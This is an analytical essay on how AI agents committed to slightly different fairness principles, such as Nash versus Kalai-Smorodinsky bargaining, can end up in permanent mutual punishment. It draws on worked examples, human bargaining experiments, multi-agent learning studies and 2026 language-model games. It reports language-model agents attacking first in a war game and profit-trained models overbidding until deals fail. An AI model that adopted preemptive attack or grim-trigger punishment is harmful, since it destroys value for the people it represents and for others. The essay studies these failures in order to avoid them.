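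Kokotajlo did not claim that this is the default outcome. In a comment under the essay, one reader recalled groups of people who had "mutually grim-triggered each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles", even though they were trying to be rational. The comment gives no details, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens or how slight the differences were. But a small bargain shows that the difference can be very slight.

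### One pie, two fair splits

Suppose two AIs, Ana and Ben, can share a pie if they agree on how to split it, and get nothing if they don't. Ana's utility is her share, x, and Ben's is the square root of his share, √(1 − x). The whole pie is worth 1 to each of them, but a quarter of it is already worth 0.5 to Ben. He therefore values a guaranteed quarter as much as a coin toss for the whole pie, whereas Ana would need a guaranteed half.

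The Nash principle maximises the product of their gains, x√(1 − x). Squaring the product doesn't change where its maximum lies, so we can maximise x²(1 − x) instead. Its slope is 2x − 3x², which is zero at x = 2/3.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get. The most either could get is 1, so

x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, which gives x = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

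| Principle | Ana's share | Ben's share | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Both principles give Ana more than half of the pie, because Ben benefits so much from a small share. Their splits differ by only 0.049 of the pie. The product of the utilities, which the Nash principle maximizes, is less than 1% lower at the other principle's split (0.382) than at the Nash solution (0.385).

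Suppose Ana has committed to the Nash principle and Ben to the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle. Ana asks for 0.667, but Ben's principle allows her only 0.618, so he sees her as a bully. Ben asks for 0.382, but Ana's principle allows him only 0.333, so she sees him as one too. Their claims add up to 1.049, which is more than the total available. Each has committed to resisting bullies, so both get nothing.

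Ana has given up the 0.618 that Ben would have let her have by insisting on another 0.049, and Ben has given up a utility of 0.577 by insisting on another 0.041. If the pie were a joint venture worth $10 million a year, they would have lost the whole venture over a disagreement about less than $500,000 a year.

If Ana faced only this bargain, holding out for 0.667 would make sense only if she were at least 93% sure that Ben would give way (0.618 divided by 0.667 is about 0.93). The figure for Ben is about the same. But Ana chose her policy before she knew whom she would meet. Suppose she expected most counterparts to be flexible enough to accept whatever she insisted on, and a few to have committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle. Insisting on 0.667 would get her 0.667 from the flexible ones and nothing from the others, while insisting on 0.618 would get her 0.618 from everybody. Insisting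 on 0.667 is therefore better as long as fewer than about 7% of her counterparts have made the rival commitment.

Ana and Ben could therefore each have a sensible policy, given their beliefs, and still destroy the pie if they met. But an agent that thought the rival principle was at all popular would do better to settle for the smaller share, so a clash over a twentieth of the pie requires both sides either to be very confident that the other principle is rare or not to have considered it. An agent that committed after thinking "for a little while" may well not have considered it. When the principles are further apart, less confidence is enough. If the rival principle allowed Ana only 0.5 and her own allowed her 0.75, insisting on 0.75 would be the better choice unless more than a third of her counterparts had committed to the rival.

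### Which way the principles differ

If Ana and Ben swap principles, they disagree about fairness exactly as much as before, but the problem disappears. Ana holds the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle and asks for 0.618, while Ben holds the Nash principle and asks for 0.333. Each asks for less than the other considers fair, so neither sees the other as a bully. Their claims add up to 0.951, leaving 0.049 of the pie to share.

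| | Ben holds Nash (claims 0.333) | Ben holds Kalai-Smorodinsky (claims 0.382) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana holds Nash (claims 0.667)** | Total 1.000: deal | Total 1.049: both get nothing |
| **Ana holds Kalai-Smorodinsky (claims 0.618)** | Total 0.951: deal, with some left over | Total 1.000: deal |

So different principles are dangerous only when each side's principle gives that side more than the other's would. If Ana and Ben each chose between these two principles by tossing a coin, they would clash a quarter of the time.

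They are unlikely to toss a coin, though, because each side in a negotiation tends to pick the view of fairness that favours it, as Nalebuff observed. Here the Nash principle favours Ana and the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle favours Ben, and that is the only combination that ends in conflict. If each picks the favourable principle 80% of the time, they clash 64% of the time. An agent may make this choice sincerely, since the arguments for both principles are respectable and it may be more convinced by the one that benefits it.

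Having more principles to choose from makes the conflict worse. The utilitarian principle, with utilities scaled as above so that the whole pie is worth 1 to each player, gives Ana 0.75. Cutting the pie in half gives her 0.5. If Ana and Ben each pick their favourite of the four principles, she claims 0.75 and he claims 0.5, which together exceed the pie by a quarter. Even if both choose at random, they clash in 6 of the 16 combinations, or 37.5% of the time.

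An agent that commits very early may not know which principle will favour it, because that depends on whom it meets and what they bargain over. The Nash principle helps Ana here because Ben's utility flattens out as his share grows, but it would help Ben if Ana's utility flattened out instead. This uncertainty makes it hard for an agent to choose a principle to suit itself, which should make clashes less likely in any one bargain.

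Permanent punishment becomes more likely if the same two agents bargain repeatedly. Suppose Ana always follows the Nash principle and Ben always follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle. Their claims will overlap in some bargains and leave something unclaimed in others. If each bargain has a one in ten chance of an overlap, and a single overlap sets off permanent punishment, Ana and Ben have a 12% chance of avoiding punishment for twenty bargains and a 0.5% chance of avoiding it for fifty.

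### From a full deal to nothing

When punishment is all-or-nothing, the outcome depends on whether the claims overlap at all. The table keeps Ana's claim at 0.667 and varies the share that Ben's principle allows her.

| Share that Ben allows Ana | Total of the claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.967 | Deal, with 0.033 left over |
| 0.667 | 1.000 | Deal, with nothing left over |
| 0.666 | 1.001 | Both get nothing |
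| 0.618 | 1.049 | Both get nothing |
| 0.500 | 1.167 | Both get nothing |

Ana and Ben both get nothing whether they disagree about a sixth of the pie or a thousandth of it. A mediator who persuaded them to halve the gap between their principles therefore wouldn't help them; the mediator would have to close the gap completely or reverse it. In ordinary haggling, narrowing the gap does help, because two people who nearly agree will usually split the difference.

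Even agents that hold the same principle have no margin for error, because their claims add up to exactly the whole pie. Suppose both hold the Nash principle, but Ana has slightly misjudged Ben. His utility is his share raised to the power 0.55, but she believes the power is 0.5 (the square root). For a power r, the Nash solution gives Ana 1/(1 + r), so she claims 0.667. Ben calculates that she deserves only 0.645 and claims the remaining 0.355. Their claims total 1.022, so both get nothing.

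Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, treats this kind of mistaken belief as a separate obstacle to cooperation, which greater transparency might reduce. Here, telling Ana the true value of r would fix the misjudgement. Different notions of fairness are a problem even when payoffs are completely transparent. In the original example, Ana already knows everything about Ben's utility, and they still clash.

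The sudden drop comes more from the punishment than from the disagreement. In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Abram Demski notes that with softer enforcement, agents get closer to the Pareto frontier as their notions of fairness get closer. In April 2025, the essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* identified a potentially fatal flaw in its own argument that agents can easily resist the pressure to race. It ended up focusing on the drop too, with the narrower claim that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a bit, the proposed solution stops the small overlap from escalating to disaster. That would still be very valuable if it works, since small overlaps are to be expected between agents that are trying to be fair.

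### Punishment that looks like aggression

So far Ana and Ben have only failed to make a deal, which leaves them where they were before they met. War leaves them worse off. The failed deal leads to war because each sees the other's punishment as a new offence.

Suppose Ana asks for 0.667 and Ben punishes her by sabotaging one of her other projects. Ben thinks he is enforcing a rule against bullying. Ana thinks she was attacked for making a fair request, which is much worse bullying than asking for a slightly large share of the pie. She has committed to punishing bullies, so she sabotages something of his. Ben now sees a bully retaliating against a deserved penalty. Each round of punishment gives both of them stronger evidence, by their own standards, that the other is a bully.

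Punishment can settle a dispute when the parties share a norm. The offender can see that it broke the norm and that the norm prescribes the penalty, so it has no grounds to retaliate. Ana and Ben have different norms, so Ben's sabotage is punishment under his norm but a violation under hers.

A small difference in fairness principles can keep a conflict going even if neither agent uses a grim trigger. Suppose each agent responds to an offence by inflicting a fixed multiple of the harm it suffered, and treats the other's response as a new offence. At the start, each thinks the other has asked for 0.049 too much.

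- If they do half the harm each time, the responses shrink, and each loses another 0.049 or so in total.
- If they match the harm exactly, each loses 0.049 in every exchange, forever. After 21 exchanges each has lost more than the equivalent of a whole pie.
- If they do one and a half times the harm, the eighth exchange alone costs each of them more than a whole pie.

The rule of an eye for an eye limits revenge when both parties agree about who started the conflict. Ana and Ben disagree about that, so under this rule they keep retaliating against each other endlessly. With a grim trigger, the first perceived offense immediately starts permanent punishment.

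### What the trap requires

Permanent mutual punishment requires five conditions: the agents' interests conflict, they fix their standards before they meet, their claims overlap, the punishment is severe, and they have no way to return to cooperation. Removing any one condition would prevent it, although some of these remedies are more limited than they seem.

The choice of principle matters only because Ana's and Ben's interests conflict. If they had both preferred the same concert, they would have gone to it under any of the four fairness principles.

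The pie is lost only if both agents fix their standards in advance. If Ana met Ben before committing, she would learn that he won't allow her more than 0.618, and a consequentialist in her place would accept that. If both were still flexible, they could settle on any share for her between 0.618 and 0.667. They race to commit because each would rather the other were the flexible one.

Ana and Ben can avoid punishing each other by asking for less than they think they deserve, which their commitments allow. Ana has committed to punishing Ben if he asks for more than 0.333, and Ben has committed to punishing Ana if she asks for more than 0.618. If Ana asks for 0.618 and Ben asks for 0.333, neither punishes the other. The disputed 0.049 goes to waste, but they keep the other 95% of the pie. Demski makes a similar point about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where nobody has a reason to punish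 a player for cooperating more than the target requires. Players who don't know each other's triggers can therefore both play safe by cooperating a lot.

This can't happen in Kokotajlo's example because each agent also insists on its full fair share and treats being refused it as bullying. The agents have a reason to insist. Demski warns that a player who accepts any improvement on the status quo will end up accepting some poor deals. Also, if Ana is known to ask for less whenever someone else holds a stricter principle, others have a reason to adopt stricter principles.

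Severity is the easiest condition for an agent to change by itself. Baumann recommends proportionate punishments for both actual and perceived violations, so that the agents can keep some cooperation when full cooperation fails. If Ana and Ben let the disputed slice go to waste and each also fined the other 0.1, Ana would still have 0.518 instead of nothing. As the feud shows, though, a punishment that seems proportionate to the punisher still keeps the conflict going if it counts as a new offence and the responses don't get smaller.

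Suppose Ana and Ben could make a similar deal in every round, with a discount factor of 0.9. If they punish each other forever, they lose the entire value of cooperating. If they stop after ten rounds and then cooperate, they keep about 35% of it, and if they stop after five, they keep 59%. But a truce isn't enough by itself, because if they resume bargaining with the same principles, the first offer restarts the punishment. At least one of them also has to be able to revise its standard, for instance through a clause that lets it reconsider when it encounters a reasonable principle it hadn't thought of. The clause would need careful wording, because a bully could invent a principle just to trigger it.

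People can usually give up a fight, if only because they get tired of it. Kokotajlo's example of an exception is Inigo Montoya, the fictional swordsman who spends his life seeking revenge. It took his father's murder to make him that committed, but an AI might be able to become that committed on a whim by altering its code.

Permanent punishment also stops the agents from learning. In most negotiations, people find out what the other side considers unreasonable by asking for a little too much and watching the reaction. When the other side plays a grim trigger, one wrong guess leads to permanent punishment. As Demski notes, a player then has to guess quickly which arrangement is in force and can't experiment.

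### Greed, mistakes and bluffs

Intelligent agents can also fail to cooperate for other reasons, and the result may look the same from outside. Besides different notions of fairness, Baumann lists incompatible hawkish commitments, malevolent preferences and false beliefs about the other party. The cause matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Greed can also lead to permanent punishment. Demski gives a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which Alice cooperates two thirds of the time and threatens never to cooperate again unless Bob always cooperates. If he does, Alice averages 2⅓ per round and Bob 1⅓. Bob does best to accept this, as Ana did with Ben's lopsided arrangement in the earlier example. But if Bob has committed to the same arrangement with the roles reversed, each finds that the other doesn't always cooperate, and both defect forever. Each then gets 1 per round,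 less than the 1⅓ they would have got by letting the other exploit them.

Swapping the players' positions shows the difference between that case and the pie. If Ana sincerely holds the Nash principle, and she and Ben swapped utility functions, she would ask for 0.333 and think it fair. A greedy agent would still ask for the larger share. An agent that switches principles whenever its position changes is somewhere in between, and probably quite common. Making agents less selfish should help with greed, but it may do little for a sincere disagreement, and an agent that cares a great deal about justice may be more willing to fight for it. Kokotajlo worried about an AI with the right values that gets into fights with other value systems everywhere. He thought we might then wish we had built a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

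Mistakes can also set off a grim trigger. If two players each have a 1% chance per round of misreading the other's move, their cooperation has only about a 13% chance of surviving 100 rounds. Clearer signals and forgiveness both help. Tit for tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, can do better in a forgiving version. Baumann's explanation is that forgiveness keeps a single defection from escalating into retaliation. But Ana will request 0.667 in every round, and Ben will read her request correctly every time. If he always forgives it, he has in effect adopted her principle.

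Ana isn't bluffing, so if Ben holds firm because he thinks she is, he starts the mutual punishment. Holding firm would work against a bluffer who threatened to walk away over 0.049. The bluffer would back down, and both would still have most of the pie.

Advanced AIs might be unusually good at ruling out mistakes and bluffs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AI could let a counterpart inspect copies of it until the counterpart understood what the AI had committed to. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal is to follow a treaty between them. It also says that AIs might still fight, partly because of strategic pressures early on. If Ana and Ben inspected each other only after committing, each would learn that the other's commitment was sincere and would not change. Inspection could save the pie only if at least one of them had made a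 commitment that could change in response to what the inspection revealed.

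## Experiments with people and AI agents that hold different standards

Ana and Ben are imaginary, and they follow their principles more rigidly than most people would. Experimenters have tested the steps of their story one or two at a time, first with people and more recently with AI agents. People with different standards lose deals and start feuds, but they rarely lose everything. In one small computer game, AI agents trained separately on different standards lost almost everything.

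### Dividing a pie that both people earned

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a pie and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012), in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, had participants earn the pie first. Five days before the experiment, 92 students in Leipzig received a seven-page text about the Palace of Westminster. In the laboratory they answered 20 questions about the text, and each correct answer added €1 to a pie they would share with a partner.

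This made two standards reasonable. The equality norm gives each partner half, while the equity norm gives each a share in proportion to what they earned. Both norms give the same split when the partners earned the same amount, and the splits differ more as the contributions become more unequal.

Before learning what their partner had earned, participants entered the offer they would make for every amount from €0 to €20, and the smallest offer they would accept in each case. They fixed their policies in advance, as agents in a commitment race do, but nobody could gain by committing first.

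As proposers, 50 of the 92 people followed the equality norm and 36 followed the equity norm. As responders, 48 followed equality, 23 followed equity, and 18 would accept very little. Only three people in each role were "cherry pickers", who used the equity norm when they had earned more than their partner and the equality norm when they had earned less.

Two average participants would always have made a deal. The average proposer offered 33% of the pie to a partner who had earned none of it and about 62% to one who had earned all of it, while the average responder would have accepted 31% and 46% in those cases. Deals failed because individuals differed so much from each other.

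Winter and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every participant who followed one of the two norms had met every other. Responders would have rejected 39% of offers from someone with a different norm and 32% from someone with the same norm. The gap is statistically clear but small. One likely reason is that different norms clash in only one direction, like the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky principles in Ana and Ben's bargain. If Ana earned 70% of the pie and believes in equality, she offers Ben half, and a Ben who believes in equity gladly accepts because he expected only 30%. The 39% figure includes these pairs as well as the pairs whose norms do clash.

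Sharing a principle doesn't guarantee a deal, since responders still rejected 32% of offers from proposers who shared their norm. Two people can agree that effort should count and still disagree about how far a proposer may tilt the offer in their own favour. Differing norms raised the rejection rate only for equality proposers. Equality responders rejected 31% of their offers, while equity responders rejected 44%. For equity proposers, the rate was about the same whether the responder believed in equity (35%) or equality (36%).

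People also lost fewer deals when their standards were closer together. About 25% of offers failed when partners had contributed similar amounts, compared with about 55% when one partner had contributed almost everything. Ana and Ben, by contrast, lost the whole pie whether their claims overlapped by a sixth of it or a thousandth.

The researchers' model suggests why. Suppose someone thinks their fair share is N and receives x. Their utility is

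x − k × max(N − x, 0),

where k measures how strictly they hold to the norm. They will accept any share that makes this at least zero, so the smallest acceptable share is kN/(1 + k). Someone with k = 4 accepts 80% of what they consider fair, and someone with a very large k accepts nothing less than all of it.

Suppose Ana earned 75% of the pie and believes in equity, while Ben believes in equality. Their fair shares, 0.75 and 0.5, add up to 1.25 pies. If both have k = 4, Ana will settle for 0.6 and Ben for 0.4, so a deal is just possible. If they were any stricter, no deal would be possible. If they shared a norm, their fair shares would add up to one pie and the smallest shares they would accept would add up to less. Some deal would then always be possible, provided they knew each other's norms.

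Ana and Ben's claims added up to 1.049 pies, so they could have reached a deal if each had accepted only 5% less than they claimed. The Leipzig students varied in how much less than their fair share they would accept, which probably explains why their failure rate rose gradually. An AI that rewrites itself to resist all bullying may refuse to accept anything less than its fair share.

### Picking the standard that favours you

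Few of the students in Leipzig were cherry pickers, which is encouraging because Ana and Ben clash only when each holds the principle that favours them. But the students had a simple choice between two norms and could see exactly what each of them had earned. People have more room to favour themselves without noticing when the facts are complicated.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues studied people negotiating a settlement to a legal dispute over a traffic accident. Bargainers who knew which side they were on reached an impasse more often. The researchers argue that knowing their role led people to interpret the facts in their own favour, so each side sincerely expected more than the other thought fair. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer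 laboratory and got largely similar results.

*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had already found a similar bias in a bargaining task where failure to settle led to a strike that cost both sides money. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this research and concludes that the bias causes impasses, that it comes from evaluating information selectively, and that reducing it also reduces impasses. The review also reports the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

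These experiments suggest that the dangerous combination of principles occurs more often than it would by chance. But bargainers who didn't know their role reached fewer impasses, which supports the hope that agents will clash less if they choose their principles before they know whom they will meet. Choosing early helps less if a company builds an agent to negotiate only as a seller, because its developers know its role from the start.

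### How punishment becomes a feud

In an ultimatum game, the responder punishes the proposer by rejecting the offer, which leaves both players with nothing and ends the game. Researchers need a game in which the punished player can respond to test whether punishment leads to retaliation.

In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) used a public-good game, in which players pay into a common pot that benefits everybody. They created a disagreement about fairness by making the pot benefit some players more than others.

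A made-up example shows how unequal returns can produce two standards of fairness. Ana and Ben each have 20 tokens to keep or put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.8 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben, whoever put it there. If both contribute everything, Ana ends up with 32 and Ben with 24. Ana may think this is fair because they contributed equally. Ben may think they should end up with equal amounts, which happens if Ana puts in 20 tokens and he puts in about 13, leaving each with roughly 27. If Ben does that, Ana sees him holding back a third of his tokens. If she fines him, he sees the fine as an attack because he contributed what he considers his fair share.

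In the experiment, punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment when people disagreed in this way. The prospect of a feud kept people cooperating, but according to *Normative conflict and feuds*, the losses from feuding cancelled out all the group's gains from the extra cooperation. This is much milder than endless war, but still a poor result for a system of punishment, which is meant to leave the group better off.

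In *Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment*, Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2020) attribute people's retaliation to the motives they read into a punishment. This fits Ana and Ben's feud, in which each takes the other's enforcement for bullying. It also suggests that an agent could sometimes prevent a feud by convincing the other side that its motive was fairness. That would not be enough if the other side had committed to punishing the act whatever the motive.

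### AI agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues ran the first direct test with AI, using agents that learned to play simple games by trial and error. The researchers compared two bargaining problems with two games that have one obvious way to cooperate.

The games with one obvious way to cooperate were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Both do best in the long run if each leaves the other's coins alone.

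The first bargaining problem was the concert game, played repeatedly with the same payoffs as before (4 and 1 for Bach, 2 and 2 for Stravinsky). Neither player gains by going to a concert alone, so the only difficulty is agreeing on which one to attend.

The second was an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, in which two coins appear at once. The players get the "cooperation coin" only if they step on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin produces the largest total payoff. Under a standard based on equality as well as the total, the player who benefits less could sometimes take the disagreement coin without retaliation.

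The researchers gave some agents the utilitarian principle, which counts only the total reward, and others an "inequity-averse" principle, which subtracts a penalty when the players' rewards are unequal. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that served its principle and a punishment policy that minimised the other player's reward. During play, each agent compared the other player's move with the one the cooperative policy called for. If the difference looked like a defection, the agent switched to punishment for a while.

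The most important comparison was between *self-play*, where agents that trained together play each other, and *cross-play*, where agents that trained separately meet for the first time after training. Negotiators built separately by two companies would meet this way. The researchers scored each meeting from 0, if cooperation failed, to 1, if the result was the best possible under at least one of the principles.

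In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, separately trained agents with the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different principles did much worse. Every agent knew the other's rewards exactly, so misjudged payoffs can't explain the difference.

### Two ways of failing

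The agents failed differently in the two bargaining problems. In the concert game, a utilitarian agent kept going to Bach while an inequity-averse one kept going to Stravinsky, so both got nothing each time. Neither treated the other's choice as a defection, so neither punished it, but they also had no way to respond to the disagreement.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, agents mistook some of the other player's moves for defection and punished them, even though those moves served an impartial principle. Disagreement leads to punishment in the same way in Kokotajlo's story, and here it happened with an ordinary learning algorithm that nobody had designed to seek revenge.

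The scores for the asymmetric Coin Game show how much the agents lost. The rows give the principles that one player accepts, and the columns those that the other accepts. (The agents that accept both belong to a more flexible design.)

| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
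| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian agent in the first position and an inequity-averse agent in the second scored 0.12. Swapping their principles raised the score to 0.92, higher than two utilitarians scored. The likely reason, as with Ana and Ben's pie, is that before the swap each agent held the principle that favoured it, and after the swap each was willing to give the other more than the other asked for.

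The agents scored 0.12 even though they didn't use a grim trigger. Their punishments ended, but they started again with the same two principles, so presumably each new attempt at cooperation soon looked like another offence. With a grim trigger, the result can be proved. Stastny and colleagues consider two agents in a repeated game, each of which follows its own principle until the other departs from it once, and then punishes forever. Each would cooperate perfectly with a copy of itself. When they meet, one must eventually make a move that the other's principle forbids, and the other starts punishing it. That punishment violates the first agent's principle, so it punishes in return. From then on, neither gets more than it could secure against an opponent bent on harming it.

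In the concert game, the worst Ana can do to Ben is go to Bach every time, which leaves him with at most 1. The worst Ben can do to her is go to Stravinsky every time, which leaves her with at most 2. If both do this, they each get nothing, and an observer couldn't tell whether they were punishing each other or just insisting on their favourite concerts.

### Different standards by accident

The experimenters deliberately gave these agents different principles. Agents that used a second learning algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, came to hold different principles without being told which outcome is fair. An agent that uses this algorithm takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the other player learns.

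In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from separate training runs all cooperated with each other. In the concert game, some runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and agents from a Bach run failed to coordinate with agents from a Stravinsky run. So two developers who used the same method, and never thought about fairness, could still produce agents with incompatible standards.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, by contrast, the same algorithm mostly produced agents that behaved in an egalitarian way, so there was little disagreement to cause extra failures. In the concert game, some agents that the researchers explicitly trained on the utilitarian principle learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. A developer who checked only whether an agent cooperated with a copy of itself might not notice such a change, because two agents that always go to Stravinsky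 cooperate well.

The networks and games were very small, so the scores are weak evidence of how often more capable agents would fail. But they show that an agent's success at cooperating with its own copies in training is a poor predictor of whether it will cooperate with strangers.

### Agents that can change their standard

Stastny and colleagues then built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent has a set of acceptable principles and starts with one of them. If the other player departs from that principle, the agent checks whether the move makes sense under a different principle. If it does, the agent draws again from its own set. It punishes only when it detects a real defection.

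In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no principle in common. Flexibility also helped in the asymmetric Coin Game, where the pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the inequity-averse player also accepted the utilitarian principle, and 0.91 when the utilitarian player accepted both principles instead. An agent that adds principles to its set while keeping its original one leaves neither player worse off, and each agent has a reason to add some if it expects a deadlock otherwise.

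The method works best when the list of possible principles is short. These agents chose from a list written by their designers, so each could recognise the other's principle. Slight differences between principles might be harder to handle. If Ana's set contains the Nash principle and Ben's contains an almost identical rule that gives him 1% more, the two sets have nothing in common. An agent could instead accept a range of splits, but it then has to decide where the range ends, and the other agent has a reason to push it to that limit.

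An agent that accepts both principles will end up following the inequity-averse one whenever it meets an agent that accepts only that one. More generally, an agent that tries to guess and accommodate the other side's standard can be exploited by agents that don't. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and exploitability.

A version of the concert game shows why clever design can't remove the problem. Suppose Ana's policy is to go to Bach, and partners who accept this get 1. She worries about partners who insist on Stravinsky, so she programs herself to alternate between the two concerts with them, which gives her 3 and them 1.5 on average. But now a partner who would have accepted Bach gets more by insisting on Stravinsky, so Ana's willingness to compromise undermines the arrangement she wanted.

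To keep that arrangement stable, Ana must make sure that stubborn partners get no more than 1. A Ben who wants to protect the Stravinsky arrangement must likewise make sure that a stubborn Ana gets no more than 2. If both succeed, Ana gets at most 2 and Ben at most 1 when they meet. That is much better than nothing, but both would do better by tossing a coin between the concerts, which would give Ana 3 and Ben 1.5.

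Agents could also exploit each other by choosing how often to draw each principle. Suppose Ana and Ben each draw a concert at random and redraw whenever they pick different ones. If both draw each concert half the time, they match after two rounds on average. If Ana draws Bach 90% of the time while Ben still draws evenly, they match just as quickly, but they end up at Bach 90% of the time. Ben can respond by drawing Stravinsky 90% of the time. Each concert is then equally likely again, but matching takes between five and six rounds on average. If both raise their bias to 99%, it takes about 50 rounds. Each has a reason to be slightly more biased than the other, which resembles the commitment race that flexibility was supposed to end.

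Another approach is to let agents commit only as a group. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to propose actions, see each other's proposals, and then decide whether to commit. The proposals become binding if everyone commits; otherwise, every agent is free to act as it likes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, because an agent that refuses to commit also frees the other to defect. In several games where self-interest undermines cooperation, agents trained this way earned more than agents trained with rival methods.

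Committing before the others gives an agent no advantage here, since a commitment has no force until everyone has joined. But the device doesn't determine which plan to adopt. If Ana proposes to go to Bach and Ben proposes to go to Stravinsky, neither gains by committing to the combined plan, so their disagreement remains. Zhu and colleagues show that agents can learn to use shared commitments to overcome the temptation to defect, but those agents would still need some way to resolve disagreements about what is fair.

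### Language models that attack first

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain every fairness principle in this debate. In two studies from 2026, researchers had these models play against each other. One study used a game of war and peace, and the other used a market. Neither study bound the models to different fairness principles, so each tests only some of the conditions for mutual punishment.

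In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The payoffs were ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection, so the worst outcome was to be attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game at once. Four models played 20 games each under every condition.

In the baseline, two agents played without communicating or knowing how long the game would last. The other conditions each changed one feature.

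| Condition | Games that ended in an attack (of 80) | Attacks in the first period | Attacks by only one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 (65%) | 51 | 25 |
| Agents can send messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 | 27 |
| Three agents | 65 (81.3%) | 59 | 14 |
| Agents know the game lasts ten periods | 80 (100%) | 60 | 28 |

In the baseline, the agents fought in 65% of games on average, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Sonnet never fought, so the other three models fought in 52 of their 60 games, or 87%. Across all conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5 went to war 96% of the time and Sonnet 33%. But when the agents knew the game would last exactly ten periods, even Sonnet fought every time. Many agents reasoned backwards from the last period, where nothing deters an attack, and concluded that they should attack at the start.

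In the baseline, all but one of the wars began in the first period, before either agent had learned anything about the other. Agents that attacked often explained that doing so protected them from the worst outcome. This resembles the pressure in a commitment race to act before the other side does, although an attack in this game is a single move and doesn't bind the agent to a policy.

Messages cut the share of games that ended in war by about a third. The effect appeared even in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages, so promises they had received can't explain that early effect. The prospect of talking may have made agents more willing to wait, or the mention of messages may have made them think of the game as cooperative. Once communication began, some agents tried to write rules for themselves, though nothing enforced them. GPT-5 proposed that anyone who wanted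 to attack should announce it a round earlier.

The study can't show whether language models get into feuds, because each game ended at the first attack, before anyone could retaliate. The payoffs also made it obvious which action was hostile, whereas Ana and Ben's problem begins when two agents disagree about what counts as hostile.

### Language models that haggle

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models bargained over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Otherwise they continued, and if they ran out of rounds they got nothing. The researchers ran 320 negotiations with each of five models, varying how much each side knew about the other's limit.

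The models reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of negotiations under every condition. When both sides knew everything, the price split the gains almost evenly.

The high deal rate is limited reassurance, because the test gave models with different fairness principles little to disagree about. If the buyer values a bag of rice at $2, the seller could get $1 elsewhere, and both care only about money, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian principles all give a price of $1.50. Any price between $1 and $2 satisfies the utilitarian principle. The result shows that models can settle when there is an obvious fair price and they aren't bound to reject anything less.

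The side that knew less usually did better, which is the opposite of what standard theory predicts. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit got between 58% and 70% of the gains, and sellers who didn't know the buyer's got between 62% and 68%. The researchers attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious price and the informed side moving towards it. In the same way, an agent in a commitment race can profit from making its demand without considering what the other side will accept. The experimenters imposed the ignorance here, but an agent that saw this pattern might choose not to learn the other side's limit.

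Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, bargain harder by training it with rewards for its own profit. When they trained only the buyer or only the seller, prices moved strongly in that side's favour, and in one case the average price was so high that the untrained buyer lost money. When they trained a single model to play both sides against itself, it closed fewer deals than the untrained version, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains. This was caused by profit-seeking rather than a sincere disagreement about fairness, but either can raise demands until no deal is possible.

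A standard that works today may also stop working soon. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) entered several automated bargainers in a live competition against a changing population of agents and people. Over 18 hours, the same opponents went from accepting 45% of the bargainers' nearly equal offers to accepting 33%. The researchers' predictions worked best when they gave four-hour-old data half the weight of new data. An agent that had committed itself to the standard its opponents accepted at the start would have been out of date by the next day.

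## Refusing unfair offers by degrees

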